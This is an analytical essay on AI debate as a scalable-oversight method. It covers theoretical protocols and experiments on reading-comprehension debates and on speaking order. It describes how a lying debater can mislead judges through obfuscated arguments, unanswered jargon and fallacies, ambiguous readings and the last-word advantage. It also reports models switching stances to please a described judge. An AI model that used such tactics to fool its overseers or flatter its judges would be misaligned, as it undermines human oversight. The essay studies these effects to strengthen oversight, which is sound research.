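In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good reply to every strategy Alice might use, but he may need a different reply for each. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. Bob can't choose his estimates from Alice's subclaims alone, because she must be unable to distinguish his estimates from the truth, and that depends on what she can notice. Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice learns to recognise some of the true ones, she can bet that Bob's estimate for one of them is too low and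 gain 0.1 every time. Bob then has to learn to give those subclaims higher probabilities.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs him by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could detect an error. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation* therefore recommends training Bob several times for every time Alice is trained, so that he can adapt to her. Until he has adapted to a new kind of attack, the proof does not guarantee that he can withstand it.

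In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can use the same strategy no matter what Alice does. He calculates the sensitivity of the answers in front of him and picks at random, so he doesn't need to have foreseen Alice's argument or to know how she chose it or which answer is false. Li and colleagues call following the protocol a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

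For Alice, this is literally true whenever she can find suitable breakdowns, because telling the truth then always wins. For Bob, it depends on repeating the debate. In a single debate, he would do better by choosing a subclaim he knew was false than by picking one at random. But after enough debates, picking at random catches any false answer almost every time, so knowing which subclaim was false would help him little.

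Li and colleagues' guarantee also applies to each question separately. Prover-estimator debate limits only Alice's average reward over many questions, so she could still do well on some questions she answers wrongly. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says its authors believe such an average guarantee is necessary. Four of those authors then produced the protocol whose guarantee holds for each question.

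### Cost, human judgement and fragile arguments

Both protocols can require a lot of computation. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, because he has to give a probability for every combination of answers. With nine subclaims, this alone multiplies the bound by about 134 million. According to the paper, the number of subclaims at each level should stay small and fixed as the questions get larger. If the argument is also very stable, the debate then takes much less computation than checking the full argument.

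Li and colleagues avoid that drawback but need about ρᵈ debates to catch a false answer. For example, the 1,024-claim obfuscated argument splits each claim into two that must both be true. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, so the argument would pass Bob's check at any limit of 2 or more. But because there are ten levels of splits, Bob would catch the liar in as few as one debate in 1,024, which is no better than checking the bottom claims at random.

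Li and colleagues prove that this work is unavoidable if debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking what a person would say about particular claims. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different. The judge and an honest Bob must then ask at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ such questions between them for the judge to have an error rate of at most *e*. With ρ = 3, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is at least 25 questions. If they ask fewer, they are too likely to miss at least one set of bottom claims that would change the answer. The limit also counts Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which can need only one human judgement but may require Bob to make those predictions for the whole argument.

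All these proofs assume that human judges always answer correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating the debate gives them more chances to do so. If a person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims at random, a truthful Alice would lose at least one of 100 debates about 63% of the time. The judge could no longer reject her after a single loss, and would have to check whether she lost more often than mistakes alone would explain. The prover-estimator debate paper lists systematic human errors among its unsolved problems.

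Li and colleagues accept that going beyond their limit would require a different assumption about human judgement. The proof that a single prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE relies on looking inside the computation. They think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would require something like reading the code that produces it. Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies how far a single prover can get when the computation consults an outside source such as human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, its protocol works if the computation would still give the right result when a small share of the source's answers were wrong, or if the source has a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, which suggests that a sufficiently robust argument may not need an opposing debater.

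It is less clear how many important arguments are robust. The papers on both protocols advise suspicion of an argument that combines many uncertain judgements and fails if any one is wrong. For mathematical proofs, where every step matters, *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having a computer check the proof instead. But Barnes and Christiano's true physics arguments also depended on long chains of claims, and the two believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were short or robust enough. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the first of these protocols, Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. The 2026 version keeps "avoiding" in its title, but its abstract claims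 only to "mitigate" the problem.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win without understanding Alice's mistake, but he never rebuts anything. He may know as much as Alice about ferries or physics, but the protocol doesn't use that knowledge. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol that did use it could handle more fragile arguments.

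## Reading-comprehension debates, from single speeches to full exchanges

The proofs assume debaters who argue perfectly and judges who never make mistakes. To study ordinary debaters and judges, researchers need questions that have known answers but take a long time to check. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups took questions from QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' 2022 set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so general knowledge is little help to a judge. For each question, the experimenters kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

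The rules of these experiments ranged from one speech per side, written without seeing the opponent's, to several rounds of replies, though none of the experiments was designed to compare turn orders.

### Single speeches, then counterarguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for particular answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong. The arguments for the two answers were written independently, so neither could rebut the other.

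The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question and could search the story. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments to them did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled most hurried readers and was the one most careful readers considered the best distractor. The judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. They also did worse on the other questions when arguments were added to the quotations.

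The judges may not have given the arguments much attention. The median judge took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, so most either skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding too many of them misleading.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counterarguments that name the flaws in the other side's case. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers, who read both original arguments and wrote a counterargument to one. This is a two-round simultaneous debate with a different writer for each side in the second round.

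This time there were 16 judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could still search the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counterarguments. In the comparison condition, they saw only the quotations at each stage. They could also abstain, which paid best when they were less than 60% sure under the first payment scheme and less than 75% sure under the second.

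| Abstaining pays below | Judges saw | Correct, first and second verdict | Wrong, first and second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations only | 74.8%, 74.8% | 17.1%, 17.5% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.8%, 72.2% | 20.4%, 20.7% |
| 75% sure | Quotations only | 63.3%, 66.7% | 13.7%, 13.7% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 60.6%, 64.7% | 13.3%, 13.3% |

Under the first scheme, the counterarguments made almost no difference. Under the second, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 percentage points after the counterarguments, but also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw only additional quotations. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy from either the arguments or the counterarguments.

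In a sample of four stories, 90% of the writers' counterarguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Raters gave both kinds more than 7 out of 10 for quality.

A more likely explanation is that a debater can often attack the other side's answer without reading the other side's speech. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The debater defending the correct answer pointed out in its opening argument that the story never mentions bounty hunters, so the judge learned nothing new when a counterargument repeated the point. In the ferry dispute, by contrast, the truth-teller could not have anticipated the claim about the slow clock.

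The judges also needed a rebuttal less than judges who cannot see the source, because they could spend their five minutes looking for the answer themselves. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, so there was no clear falsehood to expose in a rebuttal.

### Alternating replies before a judge who can stop the debate

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Most of their debaters were students on New York University's debate team. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotations. The debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then replied in alternating turns, and the judge could comment or ask questions before each round of replies. The judge's score fell slightly with every extra round, to discourage judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

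The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, but not because they saw more of the story. Consultants revealed 402 characters of new quotations per round, while the two debaters together revealed 362. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge drew the same inference from silence. But consultancy removes the other side's case as well as its replies, so the replies may not explain the whole gap.

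When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4's debates averaged 3.8 rounds, which gave it plenty of opportunities to reply, but it used them badly. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and the students 2.5. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for the students. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. In its consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one, so an opponent had less deception to expose.

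Letting the judge stop the debate created another problem. In about a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in student debates, the judge had stopped after the openings, before anyone could rebut. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so the losing debater could not answer whatever had changed the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues recommend requiring another round in both situations. But there were only about 24 mistakes, and judges may also stop early when the answer is obvious, so these figures do not show that longer debates would be more accurate.

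Debater B spoke last in every round after the first. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers to A and B at random, which kept speaking last from consistently favouring the honest debater. The random assignment does not show how much speaking last helped.

### Three simultaneous rounds

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judge but had the debaters speak simultaneously in every round. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model that could not see the story kept the one it found most persuasive. They chose three rounds so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third.

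In the final experiment with people, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no transcript. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy.

More rounds did not help the model judges. In a test on 400 questions with debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo judged long debates about as accurately as short ones, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second round. The best results came after one or two rounds, and the first round contains no rebuttal.

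Khan and colleagues suggest that the liar becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. Another of their results seems to conflict with this: when GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate speeches for best-of-16 sampling, it rated the liar's speeches lower in later rounds and the truth-teller's higher. Both results could be true if later rounds mostly made the judge more confident in verdicts it would have got right anyway.

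People might benefit more than model judges from extra rounds. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. The survey recorded only what the judges believed would help, and the experiment that varied the number of rounds used model judges. The two kinds of judge may well differ, since Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments.

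Letting the judge ask questions did not improve accuracy either. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge could write to the debaters after each round, for instance to question a doubtful claim. Human judges were exactly as accurate with or without this option, and model judges were less accurate with it. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges direct the debate to the points they are least sure about.

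Quotations helped judges more than the debaters' arguments did. Khan and colleagues tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, and both. The model judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Two years earlier, Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done better with quotations alone than with both. Removing the arguments also removed the rebuttals, so on these questions the debaters' prose, including their rebuttals, helped the liar more than the truth-teller.

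That could change with better debaters. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the truth-teller had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of them. In 26%, it had a chance to rebut its opponent but did not respond adequately. Michael and colleagues found a similar failure in 21% of the judging mistakes in their student debates.

### What trained debaters did with a second speech

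Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through wins and losses in front of the judge, but the debaters in these experiments were not trained that way. Radhakrishnan tried that training at Anthropic in 2023, using reinforcement learning to train the company's Claude model on QuALITY debates. Each debater made one speech and could not respond to the other, and there were no human judges. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the experiment did not find that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled.

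Arnesen and colleagues did find such an improvement. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then had it debate copies of itself over two simultaneous rounds. On each side's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The training made the model more likely to write whichever speech left the judge more confident in its side at the end. An opening speech's score depended on the debates that followed it, so the model could learn to avoid openings that were easy to rebut.

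The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained to imitate human verdicts. On 433 test questions, its accuracy was about four percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only on transcripts.

To see where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy. The figures below are averages over models at different stages of training.

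| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters, who can reply in the second round | 77% |

Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points, but seven of those came from letting the judge read a case for each answer side by side. Rebuttal accounts for at most the other two, which may instead reflect how the consultants were trained. They had trained without an opponent, and by the end of training, 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

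Arnesen and colleagues checked this by training another set of models to make only one speech. A one-round debate has the same format as two consultants judged together, since neither side hears the other. Yet in the second half of training, the models trained to debate gave the judge better material than those trained as consultants. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Competing against an opponent seems to have improved the speeches even when no one could reply to them.

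More skilled one-round debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, so the lack of a rebuttal does not by itself explain why Radhakrishnan found no improvement.

The two-round debaters used their second speeches to criticise each other, as they had been prompted to do. In one published transcript, they argue about whether a family is travelling as missionaries or to make money. One debater opens its second speech by calling the other's case a "misinterpretation of Grampa's words", and the other opens by alleging a "misinterpretation of Reba's words". Each then disputes what the other's quotation shows. Because the truth-teller and the liar open with nearly the same sentence, their openings don't help the judge tell them apart. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such exchanges affected the judge's decisions.

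There is one hint that replies might matter on harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if their partly trained debater chose the correct answer when allowed to pick a side, which it did 66% of the time. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with two consultants judged together. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. The larger gap on hard questions could equally come from rebuttal or from the better speeches that debate training produces.

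Arnesen and colleagues took the simultaneous format from Khan and colleagues, rather than choosing it because a comparison of turn orders had favoured it. Its practical advantages are that both sides have the same information in each round and that experimenters can swap the speeches to control for the judge's position bias.

All of these model debaters date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may be much better at finding the flaw in an opponent's case. Arnesen and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments also found no gain in accuracy from more rounds. Those experiments confirmed debate's advantage on reading comprehension but found weaker results on other kinds of questions.

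### Why the studies do not rank the turn orders

Comparing the studies does not establish that judges started to benefit once debaters could hold a full exchange, and the table shows why. The last column is the judge's accuracy with debate minus its accuracy in the comparison condition, in percentage points.

| Study | Debaters and judges | Chances to rebut, per side | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Difference |
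|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one speech | People, people | 0 | 90 seconds | Quotations only | −1.6 (on half the questions) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two speeches | People, people | 1 | Five minutes | Quotations only | −2.6 (first payment scheme) |
| Michael and colleagues | People, people | About 1.7 | Quotations | Consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, people | About 2.8 | Quotations | Consultancy | −2 |
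| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, people | 2 | Quotations | Consultancy | +10 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4-Turbo | 1 | Quotations | Consultancy | +9 |

GPT-4's debates in the study by Michael and colleagues had the most opportunities for rebuttal of any discussed here, but they showed no advantage for debate. The two ten-point gains came from debates with different turn orders. Debaters took alternating turns after the openings in one and spoke simultaneously throughout in the other.

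The studies' different baselines explain part of the pattern. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge who already had the best quotations for both answers. The later studies used a much easier baseline to beat, a consultant who argued for only one answer and might be lying. If Khan and colleagues had used their quotations-only condition as the baseline for the model judge, debate would have lost there too.

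Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed, and attributed their success to longer debates and to judges who could not read the story but could ask questions. Khan and colleagues later cast some doubt on two of these explanations, finding that questions did not help human judges and that extra rounds did not help model judges. Hiding the story remains a plausible explanation, since a judge who cannot look for the answer has to rely more on the debaters.

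The judges' effort also differed. Parrish and colleagues' first judges earned 15 cents per question plus a 40-cent bonus for a correct answer, and worked against a 90-second timer. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, told them the correct answer after each debate and ranked them on a leaderboard. Khan and colleagues spent weeks testing designs with their judges before the final experiment. Debater skill matters too, since human judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models and kept the debates simultaneous.

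The closest comparison between two studies with different turn orders uses GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4, as the debater. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters alternated replies, and human judges were right 78% of the time. Khan and colleagues used the same model in their first trial with people, with simultaneous speeches and no best-of-N sampling. Human accuracy was at least 86% in that trial and in all their other debates between GPT-4 models without judge questions. Simultaneous speech may not explain the higher accuracy, because the prompts and judges also differed. Michael and colleagues also kept only questions that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, and their judges lost points for continuing a debate. Chance could also account for much of the gap, because the 78% figure comes from only 87 debates and has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

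## Direct comparisons of the two turn orders with language models

Two studies ran both turn orders with the same models and questions, which none of the reading-comprehension studies did. Kenton and colleagues (2024) measured judge accuracy and found no significant difference between the orders. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured win rates and found that the second speaker usually had the advantage in sequential debate. Both results can be true, because a judge can favour whoever speaks last and still reach the correct verdict almost as often as in simultaneous debate.

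### Nine tasks and no detectable difference in accuracy

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to one correct and one incorrect answer. In three of the datasets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Five others had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated a copy of itself for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per speech. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

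Most of their debates were simultaneous and used best-of-4 sampling, but for the comparison of turn orders each debater wrote only one version of each speech. The debater called Alice came before Bob in the transcript under both orders.

Kenton and colleagues thought sequential turns might favour Bob, the debater who had the last word. But they found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns, and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

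Rebuttal hardly mattered in these debates, though, whatever the turn order. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy either, even though it removed four chances to rebut. If those four chances did not measurably help the judge, the one extra chance that sequential turns provide was unlikely to help.

On the questions without a hidden text, debate itself helped the judges little. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone, but chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one. Changing the order of the speeches can't make much difference when the judge learns so little from them.

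The prompts may also have led Bob to waste his extra chance to rebut Alice. The published prompts are the same for both turn orders. They tell a debater to plan a case for its own answer in the first round, list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. In a sequential debate, Bob reads Alice's opening before he writes his own, but his instructions for that speech don't ask him to criticise it.

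Judges sometimes fail to use a correct rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the truth-teller had pointed out the flaw in the liar's argument. The other twelve used questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the liar won by choosing the reading that suited its answer. In two more, the liar got an inattentive judge to look at only part of the question. Another speech might have helped with the ambiguous questions, but not in the debates where the judge had already read the correct rebuttal and ignored it.

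### The second speaker's advantage on questions without a right answer

Carro and colleagues used subjective questions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. They started with 300 and kept the 145 that each of their four debaters answered consistently across different wordings. The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every debate.

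Every model debated every other, which gives six pairings. In the sequential version, each pair debated each question twice, once with each model opening, for a total of 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 of them, and would win 163 or more, or 127 or fewer, by chance only about 4% of the time.

In five of the six pairings, the second speaker's wins were well above what chance would explain, so it must have won more than 56% of the debates. In the sixth, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker also won more than half, but not by a significant margin.

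The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the test assumes that the 290 debates are independent, although they come in pairs on the same 145 questions. If both debates in a pair always favoured the same speaking position, there would be only 145 independent results, and the second speaker would need to win about 59% of the debates to pass the test.

Turn order had little effect on which models were most persuasive overall. The table gives each model's Elo rating, where zero is average and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

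| Debater | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

The ratings are similar because every model spoke first as often as second in the sequential debates, so it lost in one position whatever it gained in the other. Only the bottom two models changed places, with GPT-4o going from a clear lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash to six points behind, almost a tie. Balancing the order in this way is enough for ranking debaters, but individual verdicts still depend on order as much as before.

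Carro and colleagues' prompts did more to encourage the second speaker to use its position than Kenton and colleagues' did. From its first speech on, their second speaker could see the transcript and was told to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning. That could be one reason why speaking second had a visible effect.

### Which stance went second

The stance each model defended, rather than the speaking order, could also explain the result. In the sequential debates, the opening model chose its stance and its opponent had to take the other one. Carro and colleagues then repeated the debate with the other model opening and choosing. They argue that this rules out any effect of who defended what, since each debater opens once and argues both stances. But whether each stance also opens once depends on what the models choose.

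| Choices when opening | Debate opened by model A | Debate opened by model B | Stance that goes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose "look up the answers" | A: look them up; B: don't | B: look them up; A: don't | "Don't" both times |
| A chooses "look them up", B chooses "don't" | A: look them up; B: don't | B: don't; A: look them up | Each stance once |

When both models choose the same stance, the second speaker always argues the other stance. If the judge prefers that other stance, the second speaker wins both debates even if turn order has no effect.

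The opening model's choice of stance was probably not neutral either. Before choosing, the model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often switched to the stance that this judge would like. The actual judge had no such views, because Carro and colleagues told it to be objective. In trying to please the described judge, the opening model could therefore leave the stance it believed in to its opponent. If the opponent shared that belief, it had a further advantage, since Carro and colleagues found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

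Over the 12 sequential debates on each question, the judge chose the same stance 85.9% of the time on average, whoever defended it. With a preference this strong, the second speaker would win 60% of debates even if order had no effect, provided the opening model took the less favoured stance in 64% of them.

The pattern of wins fits either explanation. Carro and colleagues tested which model was stronger but left out ties, which are pairs of debates on one question in which each model won once. Six pairings of models and 145 questions make 870 pairs of debates, and the tests used only 358 of them. In a tied pair, the same speaking position must have won both debates. An advantage for the second speaker would produce many such ties, but so would a judge with a fixed preference when both models open with the same stance.

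The existing debates could help separate the effect of speaking second from a preference for one stance. Where the models opened with different stances, each stance came second once, so a fixed preference would help the first speaker as much as the second. If the second speaker still won well over half of those debates, stance could not be the reason.

Even then, it would be unclear how much of the advantage came from replying and how much from being read last. Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates could be used to estimate this, because the same judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. Suppose the side that appeared second won 55% of simultaneous debates and 65% of sequential ones. Reading order would then account for five of the fifteen percentage points above an even split. The other ten would come from the extra rebuttal and from having a last speech that nobody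 could answer.

### How both results can hold

Even if the second speaker's advantage is real, it might have little effect on accuracy. A simple model, which neither study used, illustrates this. Let *t* be the strength of the truth-teller's case and *b* the benefit of speaking second. The truth-teller wins with probability *s*(*t* + *b*) when it speaks second and *s*(*t* − *b*) when it speaks first, where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If *t* = 1 and the truth-teller speaks second in half of the debates, the results are as follows.

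| Benefit of speaking second (*b*) | Truth-teller wins when second | Truth-teller wins when first | Second speaker wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 84.2% | 61.1% |

With *b* = 0.5, the second speaker wins almost 60% of debates, but the judge's accuracy falls by only 1.1 percentage points. Speaking second raises the truth-teller's chance of winning by 8.7 points and speaking first lowers it by 10.9, so the two effects nearly cancel. A larger benefit reduces accuracy more because the truth-teller already wins nearly every debate when it speaks second, so any further gain there is too small to offset its losses when it speaks first.

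An experiment the size of Kenton and colleagues' could not have detected a fall of 1.1 points. With 128 questions and 72% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points for each turn order and about 5.6 for the difference between them, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 11 points either way. Combining all nine datasets would reduce the margin to just under 4 points. Asking the same questions under both orders narrows it further, by an amount that depends on how often the two verdicts agree. An 80% chance of detecting the fall would require a separate set of more than 25,000 questions for each order.

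Win rates show the effect much more clearly. In 290 debates, the standard error of the second speaker's win rate is about 3 points, while a benefit of 0.5 changes that rate by almost 10 points.

Sequential turns might also help the truth-teller enough to offset the second speaker's unfair advantage. If the extra rebuttal made the truth-teller's case slightly stronger, raising *t* from 1 to about 1.06, accuracy would return to 73.1%. Equal accuracy under the two orders could therefore mean either that these effects cancel out or that turn order has no effect.

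For the same reason, equal accuracy doesn't justify Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the asymmetry is unimportant. They could test this conclusion on their own data by counting how often Bob wins under each order. Bob appears second in the transcript under both orders, and they assigned him the correct or incorrect answer at random, so neither his position nor his assigned answer would explain a higher win rate under sequential turns. In these two respects, their debates are better suited than Carro and colleagues' to measuring the last-word advantage.

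The same formula can describe two debaters of unequal skill if *t* stands for the stronger one's lead. The skill gap explains only a little of why the pairing of o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant advantage for the second speaker. In sequential debates, o3 won 76% of the time, and order decides fewer debates when one debater is that much stronger. But with *b* = 0.5, the second speaker's win rate would drop only from 62% between equal debaters to 59%, which is still above the 56% needed for significance. Speaking second must have been worth less in that pairing, unless the difference was due to chance or to the stances the two models chose.

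The model assumes that speaking second helps the truth-teller and the liar equally. Sequential turns could raise accuracy noticeably if replying helps mainly whoever is right, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's list-and-refute procedure, or lower it if replying helps mainly the liar, which can fit its story to evidence it has just read. Carro and colleagues' questions have no correct answers, so their study cannot show which happens.

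### Whether coming last helps by itself

Psychologists studied the effect of the order of arguments long before anyone ran debates with language models. Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, gave people the arguments from a damages trial in two blocks, each containing one side's whole case. The blocks were the same whichever came first, so going second gave neither side a chance to rebut.

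The effect of position depended on when the delay occurred. When a week passed between the two blocks and people gave their verdicts immediately after the second, they favoured the side they had heard last. When the blocks came one after the other but people gave their verdicts a week later, they favoured the side they had heard first. With no delay at either point, neither side had a clear advantage.

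In most AI debate experiments, a person reads the whole debate in one sitting and decides immediately, which is closest to Miller and Campbell's case with no delay. Their result therefore gives no particular reason to expect human judges to favour a speaker just for going last. The risk would be greater if the debate ran for days and the judge ruled soon after the final speech.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation for position bias in a model judge, because the judge has access to the full transcript when it gives its verdict. Kenton and colleagues still found that their model judges often favoured one answer position over the other. They also found that this bias was stronger when the judges assessed debates than when they answered questions directly or judged a consultant.

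The direction of the bias also varies between settings. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker, but in group discussions between models rather than debates before a judge.

A recent experiment with people used sequential debate, but its design cannot show whether speaking order affected the verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate between two language models about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The debaters took turns describing the scene, then making their accusations, then rebutting each other.

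Liu and colleagues used only four stories. The truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two, so any effect of speaking order would be mixed up with differences between the stories. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from those differences.

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies could sway the judges. On average, these tricks moved the verdict 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). To isolate the effect of the tricks, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. The opponent was therefore still answering the original version, and could not point out the fallacy or object to the jargon. The result shows the effect of rhetoric that goes unanswered. A debater who had read the altered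 speech might have reduced that effect.

### Randomising the order, running both, or finishing together

The remedy that takes the least compute is to choose at random who speaks first, so that the truth-teller and the liar have the last word about equally often. Kenton and colleagues recommend randomization for position bias, after testing the alternative of running every debate a second time with the answers' positions swapped. The second run did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variation in the results.

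Khan and colleagues recommended judging every debate in both orders, but according to Kenton and colleagues, their single-order tests always put the correct answer first. Any preference for the first answer would have made the judge look more accurate than it was. With *t* = 1 and a benefit of 0.5 for the first position, the judge would appear 81.8% accurate, whereas randomising the order would remove this error and give 72.0%.

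It does not remove the bias from the verdicts. In the same example, a truth-teller in a sequential debate still wins only 62.2% of the time when it speaks first, compared with 81.8% when it speaks second. The bias matters little to an experimenter averaging over many questions, but much more to someone who needs the right answer to one of them.

Running both orders can help with a single question if the judge's two verdicts are combined. Kenton and colleagues scored the verdicts separately, so they did not test this. Suppose *b* = 0.5 and the arguments are otherwise as convincing in one order as in the other. The two verdicts would agree on about 80% of questions, and 77% of those verdicts would be correct. On the remaining 20%, the second speaker would win both times, so each answer would win once. Settling those questions by coin toss would bring overall accuracy back to 72.0%, but a person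 could review them instead.

If the judge also gives its confidence in each verdict, adding up that confidence (measured on the scale of *t* and *b*) would restore accuracy to 73.1%, because each answer speaks second once and the last-word advantages cancel. This is a gain of 1.1 points, but it takes two debates instead of one. The gain would be larger if the last-word advantage were larger. With *b* = 2, the same procedure would raise accuracy from 61.1% to 73.1%.

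Since the judge cannot simply reread a sequential debate in the opposite order, the debaters have to start again. They may argue better or worse the second time, so a different verdict is not always due to the change in order.

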